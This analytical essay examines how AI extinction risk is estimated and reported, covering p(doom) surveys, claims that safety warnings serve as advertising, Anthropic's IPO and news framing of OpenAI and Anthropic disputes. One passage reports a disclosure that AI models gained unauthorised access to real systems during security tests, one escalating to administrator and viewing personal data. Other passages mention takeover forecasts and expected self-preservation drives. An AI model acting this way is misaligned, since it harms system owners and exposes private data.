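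Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

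The recent record offers a test of Ball's complaint that insiders are poor forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public badly underestimated that progress, as did superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took between six and 18.

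Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in the result, but this test is more systematic than Ball's few examples, and its results favour the insiders. It covers only predictions about what AI can do, and someone who correctly predicts that a model will solve hard maths problems may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

News reports can easily blur the two kinds of forecast. Mowshowitz distinguishes several events that people might mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a capable system, the point after which humans can no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover and the death of everyone. Kokotajlo's group forecasts the first of these. Christiano warns of a takeover, which people might survive.

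### What goes into a p(doom)

A p(doom) is one person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Weather forecasters can check how often it rained on the days they gave a 10 percent chance, but there are no past superintelligences to check a p(doom) against. Interviewers usually just ask for the number, and the answer is often a round figure. More careful forecasters multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as Marcus's four conditions, but they still have to guess each probability.

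People who give a percentage don't all mean the same disaster. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. One person can also use the same number for different outcomes. When BBC radio asked Hinton in December 2024 about AI wiping out humanity within three decades, he answered 10 to 20 percent. The following April, on CBS, he gave the same range for AI taking over.

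In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave separate probabilities for different disasters. The AI specialists' median probabilities by 2100 were 3 percent for AI causing human extinction and 12 percent for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were about 0.4 percent and 2 percent. A newspaper could therefore report a risk four or five times higher from the same group by choosing the broader definition of disaster.

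The period a percentage covers matters at least as much. If Ana says there is a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, and Ben says there is a 10 percent chance of it ever happening, a headline could give both of them a p(doom) of 10 percent. But Ana must put the chance of extinction ever happening at 10 percent or more, because it could also happen after the ten years, and Ben must put the chance within ten years at 10 percent or less, because his figure also covers all the time after that.

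To turn their answers into a comparison, suppose that Ana thinks the risk stays the same in every decade. After *t* years her total is

1 − 0.9^(t / 10)

Suppose that Ben thinks the risk is constant for a century and then disappears.

| Time from now | Ana's chance of extinction | Ben's chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1% |
| 30 years | 27% | 3% |
| 100 years | 65% | 10% |

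On these assumptions, Ana sees about ten times as much danger in the coming decade as Ben does. But they would agree if both thought all the danger lay in the next ten years, perhaps because by then people will either have solved alignment or be dead. A reader can't tell from the 10 percent figure alone which case applies.

Someone who gives a p(doom) may also be assuming that nobody will act on the warning. A person who says 20 percent "if we carry on like this" might say 5 percent after an international agreement. If countries made the agreement and humanity survived, the original warning would look like a false alarm, although it might have been right and useful.

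### The 5 percent median and later surveys

Articles about AI risk often say that the median AI researcher gives a 5 percent chance of extinction. The number comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The team put three versions of the question to different groups.

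| Chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its power | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Because of future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Because of future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Because people can't control future AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

A median of 5 percent means at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or less. The mean answers are much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. One journalist could therefore accurately write that the typical researcher thinks the risk is small, and another that more than a third of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance.

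The answers in the last row are too high to be consistent with those in the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The time limit did not change the median, either because researchers expect that any such disaster would happen within a century or because they were not thinking carefully about dates.

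An earlier version of the survey produced a widely repeated statistic. In a New York Times essay in March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of more than 700 researchers had put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. That result came from the question about losing control of AI, which only 162 of the 738 participants had answered. On the more general question, the median was 5 percent.

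For a later study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and read a short article on AI.

Field found that experts' beliefs fall into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation. If that division is real, two experts can agree about how well today's models work and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, because they are imagining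 different kinds of machine.

Among all participants, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Since the two figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, a position that a story about two opposing camps leaves out.

People from industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. This doesn't fit the idea that AI workers generally exaggerate the danger to promote their products. But only 16 percent of the sample, about 18 people, came from industry, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

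Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research. Only 21 percent of participants said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. In the study, reading an article on the subject barely changed anyone's views, which counts against the idea that sceptics simply need more information.

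Experts also disagree with company leaders about how fast AI will advance. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, reported by Gizmodo, a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and AI researchers expected slower progress towards superintelligence than the leaders had promised. The panel gave its answers before METR's assessment, and in Todd's comparison experts had generally predicted slower progress than occurred. Both facts are reasons to check when a survey took place before quoting it, though neither shows that the leaders are right this time.

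### Is a guess better than no number?

Shendruk makes the main objection to p(doom), that the number only sounds scientific, and Hinton's remark about wild guesses supports it. The conditions attached to such a number also tend to get lost once a newspaper prints it. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, also calls any estimate a wild guess, though he adds that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns grow so quickly as forecasts reach further ahead that planning around them becomes impractical, and that people would do better to debate solutions to real problems.

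Nobody can score a p(doom) the way Todd scored predictions about AI's abilities. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave 10 percent was not clearly wrong, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. The best available test, though indirect, is whether a forecaster's nearer predictions come true. For example, the website for *If Anyone Builds It* points out that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July of that year. This result weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low figure for extinction, but doesn't show what the figure should have been.

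The reply is that governments can't avoid making an estimate. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as though the risk were negligible or nothing could reduce it, even if no official writes down a number. Huw Price's argument from stakes also requires a rough probability, since it depends on how unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it.

A rough range for the risk is often enough to decide whether a policy is worth its cost. Suppose a safety programme would remove one-thousandth of the risk of extinction, and a government is willing to pay $1 million for each life it expects to save. With 8 billion people alive, the programme would be worth $80 billion if the risk is 1 percent and $1.6 trillion if it is 20 percent. Officials could therefore approve a $10 billion programme without settling which figure is right, but a $500 billion programme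 would be worth funding only at the higher one. The calculation also depends on how much the programme would help, and there is even less evidence for that than for the risk itself.

Companies and governments can also tie decisions to measurable events. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company crosses it when capabilities advance, or are about to advance, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. They could settle that disagreement with better data, but more data from the same laboratory would not help Hinton choose between 10 percent and 20.

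## Do warnings from AI companies work as advertising?

A claim that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is extremely powerful, so it can promote a company even if the speaker doesn't intend it to. There is less evidence that such claims are effective promotion. Anthropic has made safety part of its image, yet in 2025 it received little news coverage, and the tone of that coverage was not clearly more favorable than that of other companies' coverage. Its public positions on safety also caused trouble with the US government. Investors still bought a record amount of its shares in November 2026, but nobody has shown that the warnings raised the price.

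The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes the accusation in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's harms. Jones complains that Coxon and Hubinger gave no evidence for their predictions and that journalists repeated them anyway, giving the industry publicity that other companies would pay heavily for. When someone announces a new catastrophe, Jones can't tell whether it is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner" (an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). Jones still thinks rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and worries that exaggeration weakens the case for taking such risks seriously.

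Jones calls these warnings criti-hype, defining the term as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) to accuse outside critics of believing companies' boasts, whereas Jones accuses the companies themselves of having a promotional motive.

The accusation has four main versions, which need different evidence.

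| Version | How a warning would help the company | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The product looks powerful | More coverage, kinder coverage or more customers |
| Investment | Future profits look enormous | Companies stress the danger to investors, who pay more for shares |
| Regulatory capture | Governments pass rules that only large firms can afford | Companies support rules that burden small rivals and resist rules that bind themselves |
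| Blame-shifting | Failures look like the machine's doing | Companies describe accidents as the AI's own acts and avoid responsibility |

### Does danger attract customers?

The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", intentionally or not. A technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation can presumably also do routine work such as answering email. A law professor writing in Flux about the 2023 Statement on AI Risk wrote that the fear of extinction can feed a more immediate fear that any business without AI will fall behind. The professor also thought most of the signatories were sincere.

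Serazio's own research offers some evidence against the claim that warnings work as advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials showed AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Companies evidently don't expect talk of extinction to win over the general public in commercials they pay for, although business customers may react differently.

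News coverage provides another test. In its study of 12,000 articles from 2025, CARMA found that OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Sam Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders and Dario Amodei 4 percent. Anthropic's emphasis on safety also did not make the tone of its coverage substantially more favorable than that of other major AI companies.

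These figures are evidence against the idea that warnings reliably bring publicity, but the comparison is rough. OpenAI's executives have warned of extinction too, and ChatGPT alone appeared in 36 percent of the articles, so the gap may mostly reflect the popularity of one product. CARMA also didn't compare coverage of Anthropic's warnings with coverage of its other announcements. CARMA has a commercial interest in the result, since companies whose message isn't working are more likely to buy its advice.

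Anthropic's share then rose to 17 percent in the first half of 2026, second only to OpenAI's 21 percent, Marketing-Interactive reported. CARMA attributed the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls rather than to a communications campaign. In the military dispute, Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This suggests that costly action attracted more attention than warnings had. The action could still have had a promotional benefit, since customers may find a safety promise more believable once a company has lost business by keeping it.

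### Does danger attract investors?

Anthropic published its prospectus, the legal document for potential investors, on 26 October 2026. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that only weeks earlier Amodei had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models. In the prospectus, Anthropic said that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also highlighted a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

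The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing was much longer than those of SpaceX and Meta. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) lists 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But it also lists 50,400 for Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, so a company can have a long risk section without a product that might end humanity.

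The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of a sales pitch, because US law requires companies to disclose important risks and shareholders can sue over an omission. It is also poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is, because lawyers include remote dangers to guard against such suits. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about risks to the rest of the public.

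Disclosure rules may also explain some of what executives said in public. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Amodei could hardly deny Coxon's concerns in September, because a draft of the prospectus already confirmed them.

The founders' letter to shareholders is better evidence for the investment version, because no law dictated its message. The founders wrote that AI harnesses "cognition itself" and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They presented Anthropic as a company founded largely to secure AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay concluded that AI's enormous risk and potential were, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

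It may seem odd that anyone would pay more for shares in a company that might destroy the world. Semafor's business desk joked about the problem in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) and tried drafting the risk factor itself. But a simple example shows how a warning could raise the price even among investors who believe it. Suppose that a company is worth $1 trillion if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and $10 trillion if AI transforms the economy and people survive. Investors think a transformation has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which would make the shares worthless. If they put the chance of a transformation at 10 percent, the company is worth

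0.9 × $1 trillion + 0.1 × 0.8 × $10 trillion = $1.7 trillion

If a frightening warning persuades them that the chance is 20 percent, the value rises to

0.8 × $1 trillion + 0.2 × 0.8 × $10 trillion = $2.4 trillion

The result depends on how governments react. If the same warning leads to rules that halve the profits from a transformation, the value falls to $1.6 trillion, and the company would have done better not to issue it.

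Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and the Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. A company can therefore warn of extinction and still find plenty of buyers for its shares. Nobody can tell from the sale whether the warning helped, because investors were also buying into a large business with some of the most capable AI models.

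### Do companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called AI "a real and mysterious creature". The Decoder reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

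The mechanism Sacks had in mind is real, because some costs of regulation, such as hiring lawyers and writing safety reports, don't grow in proportion to a company's size. If a law cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 percent.

However, the laws Anthropic has supported don't fit this pattern well. It endorsed California's SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so spares most start-ups. Lansing suspects instead that Anthropic wants to keep regulation in its own hands. Anthropic opposed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, as it stood in July 2024. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own federal bill, which would let the government block a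 model's release if there was an imminent risk of the model killing more than 50 people. That is a high bar, so the bill would do little to keep start-ups out of the market, but it could help a large company if Congress passed it instead of something stricter.

Amodei's call to slow down is ambiguous in the same way. It would restrict Anthropic's own products, and the company told investors that the rules it advocates could slow its growth. But a slowdown that bound every developer could also preserve the leading company's position.

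If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it had not succeeded by the time it went public. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. The government also imposed export controls on its models in June. Fortune quoted the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum as saying that the share offering definitely carried regulatory risk.

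The Pentagon dispute concerned how the military could use the models, so not all of this was punishment for warning about extinction. But Anthropic told investors that its positions on safety could lead to "political backlash", investigations and selective enforcement, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also complained that regulators used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors received. By then it also faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, but it expected to continue its advocacy.

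Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, also attacked the warnings, but whereas Sacks thought that fear served Anthropic's interests, Moreno saw it as an odd way to attract investors. In a letter to Amodei quoted in *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), he asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while telling them that its product might lead to their extinction. He also wanted Amodei to explain how AI could defend the country.

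### Do warnings move the blame to machines?

Jones mocks executives for fearing a loss of control when they are "the people in control". Clark's image of a creature could have the same effect on readers, since people blame a creature differently from a faulty product. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) makes the related complaint that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, the fact that American regulators no longer function.

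Anthropic's prospectus provides some evidence on whether AI companies use danger as advertising. It disclosed that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic could have blamed a rogue machine, but it reported no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That makes the people who set up the tests look more responsible. The prospectus was written for investors, though, and executives may speak differently on television.

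Warning of a danger is also a risky way to escape legal responsibility for it, because a company that has publicly predicted an accident will struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

### What can a motive show?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all the stories about hidden commercial motives "clearly false". He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is on one side of the dispute. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Other people risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably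 forfeited a large sum too.

Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. He can't have adopted these beliefs to promote a share offering 13 years after that discussion.

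This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't refute Serazio, since a company can believe in a danger and still choose to mention it when that is useful. The outsiders' views also aren't entirely independent of the insiders'. Some of the outsiders have spent years reading the same arguments and talking to the same people, so they may share the same mistakes.

People who issue warnings are not the only people in this dispute with commercial interests. Gizmodo observed that Sacks had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm had invested in it, according to Fortune (2025). The sceptic Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If having a financial stake were enough to prove someone wrong, LeCun's reassurance would be wrong as well as Amodei's alarm.

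A motive does affect how much someone's word is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a danger is real should change after a warning by the factor

P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. If a company would give the warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, the listener's estimate should stay at 5 percent. A researcher who loses money by speaking might give the warning 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. That warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's estimate should rise to about 14 percent.

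So even a purely commercial motive is no reason to lower the estimate below 5 percent. It makes the warning uninformative, but the warning may still be true. To argue that the danger is small, Jones would need evidence about what AI can do. A personal sacrifice makes a warning more credible, but it can't show that the speaker has understood the technology correctly. Measurements that outsiders can check avoid both problems, so Anthropic's redaction of the evidence METR found most informative matters more to this dispute than anyone's shareholding.

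## How were earlier company episodes told, from 2023 to the summer of 2026?

Seven episodes at AI companies put safety in the general news between May 2023 and July 2026. In the early episodes, reporters mostly treated safety as background to another story, such as a fight for control of OpenAI. In 2026 they covered companies' safety policies as stories in their own right, but the danger at issue was usually surveillance, unreliable weapons or hacking, and seldom extinction.

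| Date | Event | Main frame |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | A scientist changes his mind |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within five days | A boardroom struggle |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | The aftermath of that struggle |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | One insider's farewell warning |
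| February 2026 | The US government bans Anthropic's products | A political fight over control of military AI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos model | A precaution against hackers |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI employees sign an open letter | A call to slow down |

These labels are based on headlines, opening paragraphs and later accounts. Nobody coded a sample of coverage to produce them, so they are rougher than the results of a content analysis.

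### A scientist changes his mind

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told The New York Times he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner.

Hinton's reversal made the story compelling. He had spent his career on neural networks and had good reason to hope they were safe, so his alarm seemed more credible than a lifelong critic's. But in Entman's terms the frame was incomplete, because it included a problem and a trustworthy witness but no culprit and no proposal for government action.

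Lichtenberg argues that the warning also had no public grievance to build on. ChatGPT was five months old, AI was mostly "a story of astonishment", and data centres were not yet a political issue. The clearest follow-up was another warning, the Statement on AI Risk, which Hinton signed four weeks later. Reporters who wanted to present it as the work of scientists could put his name near the top.

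### The boardroom struggle at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, who ran the commercial company it oversaw. Its announcement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The first reports relied on that phrase because the board gave little other explanation. One of them, collected in AllSides' *Sam Altman Is Out at OpenAI; Mira Murati Will Be Interim CEO* (2023), used the phrase in its first sentence.

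By the next day journalists were telling a more familiar story, about a corporate power struggle. A report in AllSides' *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023) had "boardroom coup" in the headline and soon turned to Microsoft's $13 billion investment. Forbes, excerpted by AllSides (2023), cited four sources in reporting that investors were plotting a "counter-coup" to restore Altman.

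The left-leaning Guardian's weekly edition and the business magazine Forbes both presented Altman's absence as the problem, though they emphasised different things. The Guardian's headline, *Disrupted Figurehead's exit plunges AI sector into chaos* (Milmo, 2023), stressed the damage to a whole industry, and the article's opening described AI as a revolution that had "enthralled and alarmed the world". Forbes concentrated on the investors' plans. A reader who accepted that Altman's absence was the problem would naturally see his return as the remedy, whereas someone who thought the problem was weak oversight of a powerful technology would have wanted a stronger board.

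CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) compared the upheaval around Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to an episode of the television satire *Silicon Valley*. The photograph above that comparison showed Altman at the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park two weeks before he was dismissed.

This version of the story reached a large audience. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* found that Altman's ouster produced the year's largest burst of American cable news about him or OpenAI. Business channels covered the company more than general news channels did, although CNN mentioned it about as often as Fox Business. The project counted only mentions, so its figures don't show how often presenters brought up safety.

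News reports raised AI safety from the first evening. A 17 November news briefing listed with The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* reported that OpenAI's leaders had split over AI safety before Altman's dismissal, but said only that the divisions "could explain" his abrupt departure. Later accounts were not always as cautious. Time for Kids' *Tech Industry Shake-Up* stated as fact to schoolchildren that OpenAI's chief executive "was fired over disagreements about how to safely build artificial intelligence", but a few sentences later said that the directors "may have been concerned" about AI's risks.

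Later accounts moved away from this explanation. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis, wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The Decoder described a power struggle in its report on the views of Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him. Pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought Altman back after four and a half days, and Toner lost her board seat. She still considered the move a success, because Altman was now "on notice that people are watching". In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and had ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes.

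That finding came from a review OpenAI had commissioned, and the company published only a summary. Two months later Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors doubted whether Altman would let them find out about dangers, though they didn't dismiss him for building something dangerous. Both "fired over safety" and the later impression that safety had nothing to do with his dismissal were too simple.

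The immediate consequences stayed largely inside the company. The directors who had wanted closer control lost it, and politicians had no obvious reason to intervene in either the "coup" or the "counter-coup".

### Three resignations

Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. He and Leike led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, and both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

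That sentence has more of a frame than Hinton's warning did, since it attributes a problem to a company's priorities. But according to Lichtenberg, the previous November's boardroom coverage had encouraged much of the public to see trouble at OpenAI as an internal corporate matter. Lichtenberg cites no survey of how the public viewed the resignations, but the interpretation is plausible because the same people were still arguing about the same company. OpenAI responded within the month by setting up a safety committee of four directors, including Altman.

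Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril". The phrase circulated widely on X for a couple of days, but it refers to no company decision or remedy, so it is hard to build a continuing news story on it. By the end of the month Anthropic was on front pages for a different story, which had two named opponents and a deadline.

### The Pentagon and "woke AI"

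In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to reconstruct what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept them. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved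 for firms from hostile countries. He formally made the designation on 3 March.

Reporters had good access to both sides. Eleven days before the ban, a senior official told Axios that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Amodei set out the company's position in full the day before the deadline.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up with it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because he considered present systems too unreliable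 and a danger to soldiers and civilians. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for defence, and had offered to help the department improve them. He also found the government's threats contradictory, since it proposed both to exclude Claude as a security risk and to commandeer it as essential to national security.

Hegseth answered, according to AllSides' *Anthropic Faced With DOD Ultimatum Over Government Usage* (2026), that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys. This was his best argument. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who called the supply chain threat "deeply idiotic", granted part of it, accepting that commanders don't want to depend on software "subject to the whims of idealistic billionaire owners".

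In public, Hegseth relied more on a slogan he had used in a January speech at SpaceX, "Department of War AI will not be woke". In that speech he promised weapons, not "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge". Nextgov's commentary *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) objected that Claude had already made considerable progress towards the political neutrality the administration wanted.

The "woke AI" slogan reached headlines well beyond the conservative press. It appears in *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, and in Angelo's *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (2026), written for Fortune. Both outlets used quotation marks to show that the words were not their own. But phrases stand out most in headlines, and a reader who went no further would have thought the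 dispute was about political bias in chatbots, which neither of Anthropic's exceptions concerned.

### One ban, several disputes

On the evening of 27 February, news outlets agreed about what the government had done but described the dispute differently. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026), an Associated Press report, called it an "AI safety dispute" in its full headline and an "unusually public clash" about safeguards in its opening sentence. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) put the company's refusal "to enable mass surveillance, autonomous weapons" directly under the headline.

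Conservative outlets made the military's needs more prominent. The headline of The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash* did not mention safety. Beneath it the editors placed Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and the article opened with a standoff over "military access". The Washington Examiner's *Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic* was drier. It opened with the fact that Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, then mentioned "two restrictions" without immediately specifying them.

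Bloomberg Law published two versions of the story within about four hours. *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) framed it as a quarrel. *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) framed it as a setback for a company that had begun the year "on a winning streak", and treated the company's safety policy mainly as a threat to growth.

Much of the moral judgement came from the choice of nouns. The Associated Press called the contract terms "safeguards", the Examiner called them "restrictions", and Hegseth called them "ideological whims". "Safeguards" implies that the terms protect somebody, which makes a government that wants them removed look reckless, while "restrictions" implies only that they get in the way. The Daily Wire also used "blacklist", so the word favoured Anthropic less than it might seem to.

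The full articles differed less than their openings did. Further down in its article, The Daily Wire quoted Amodei's argument about surveillance at length, along with his view that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

Opinion writers were further apart. AllSides paired a Bloomberg news article with a Washington Times column. The Bloomberg article began with officials pressing Anthropic's "safety-conscious" chief executive. The columnist complained that Anthropic's executives were questioning the ethics of military missions instead of "relishing their role" in the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The pairing exaggerates the gap between left and right, because one piece is reporting and the other is opinion.

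### What the ban led to

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Earlier that day, according to Engadget, Altman had told employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Staff at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter accusing the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the ban was hardening political and cultural divisions across Silicon Valley.

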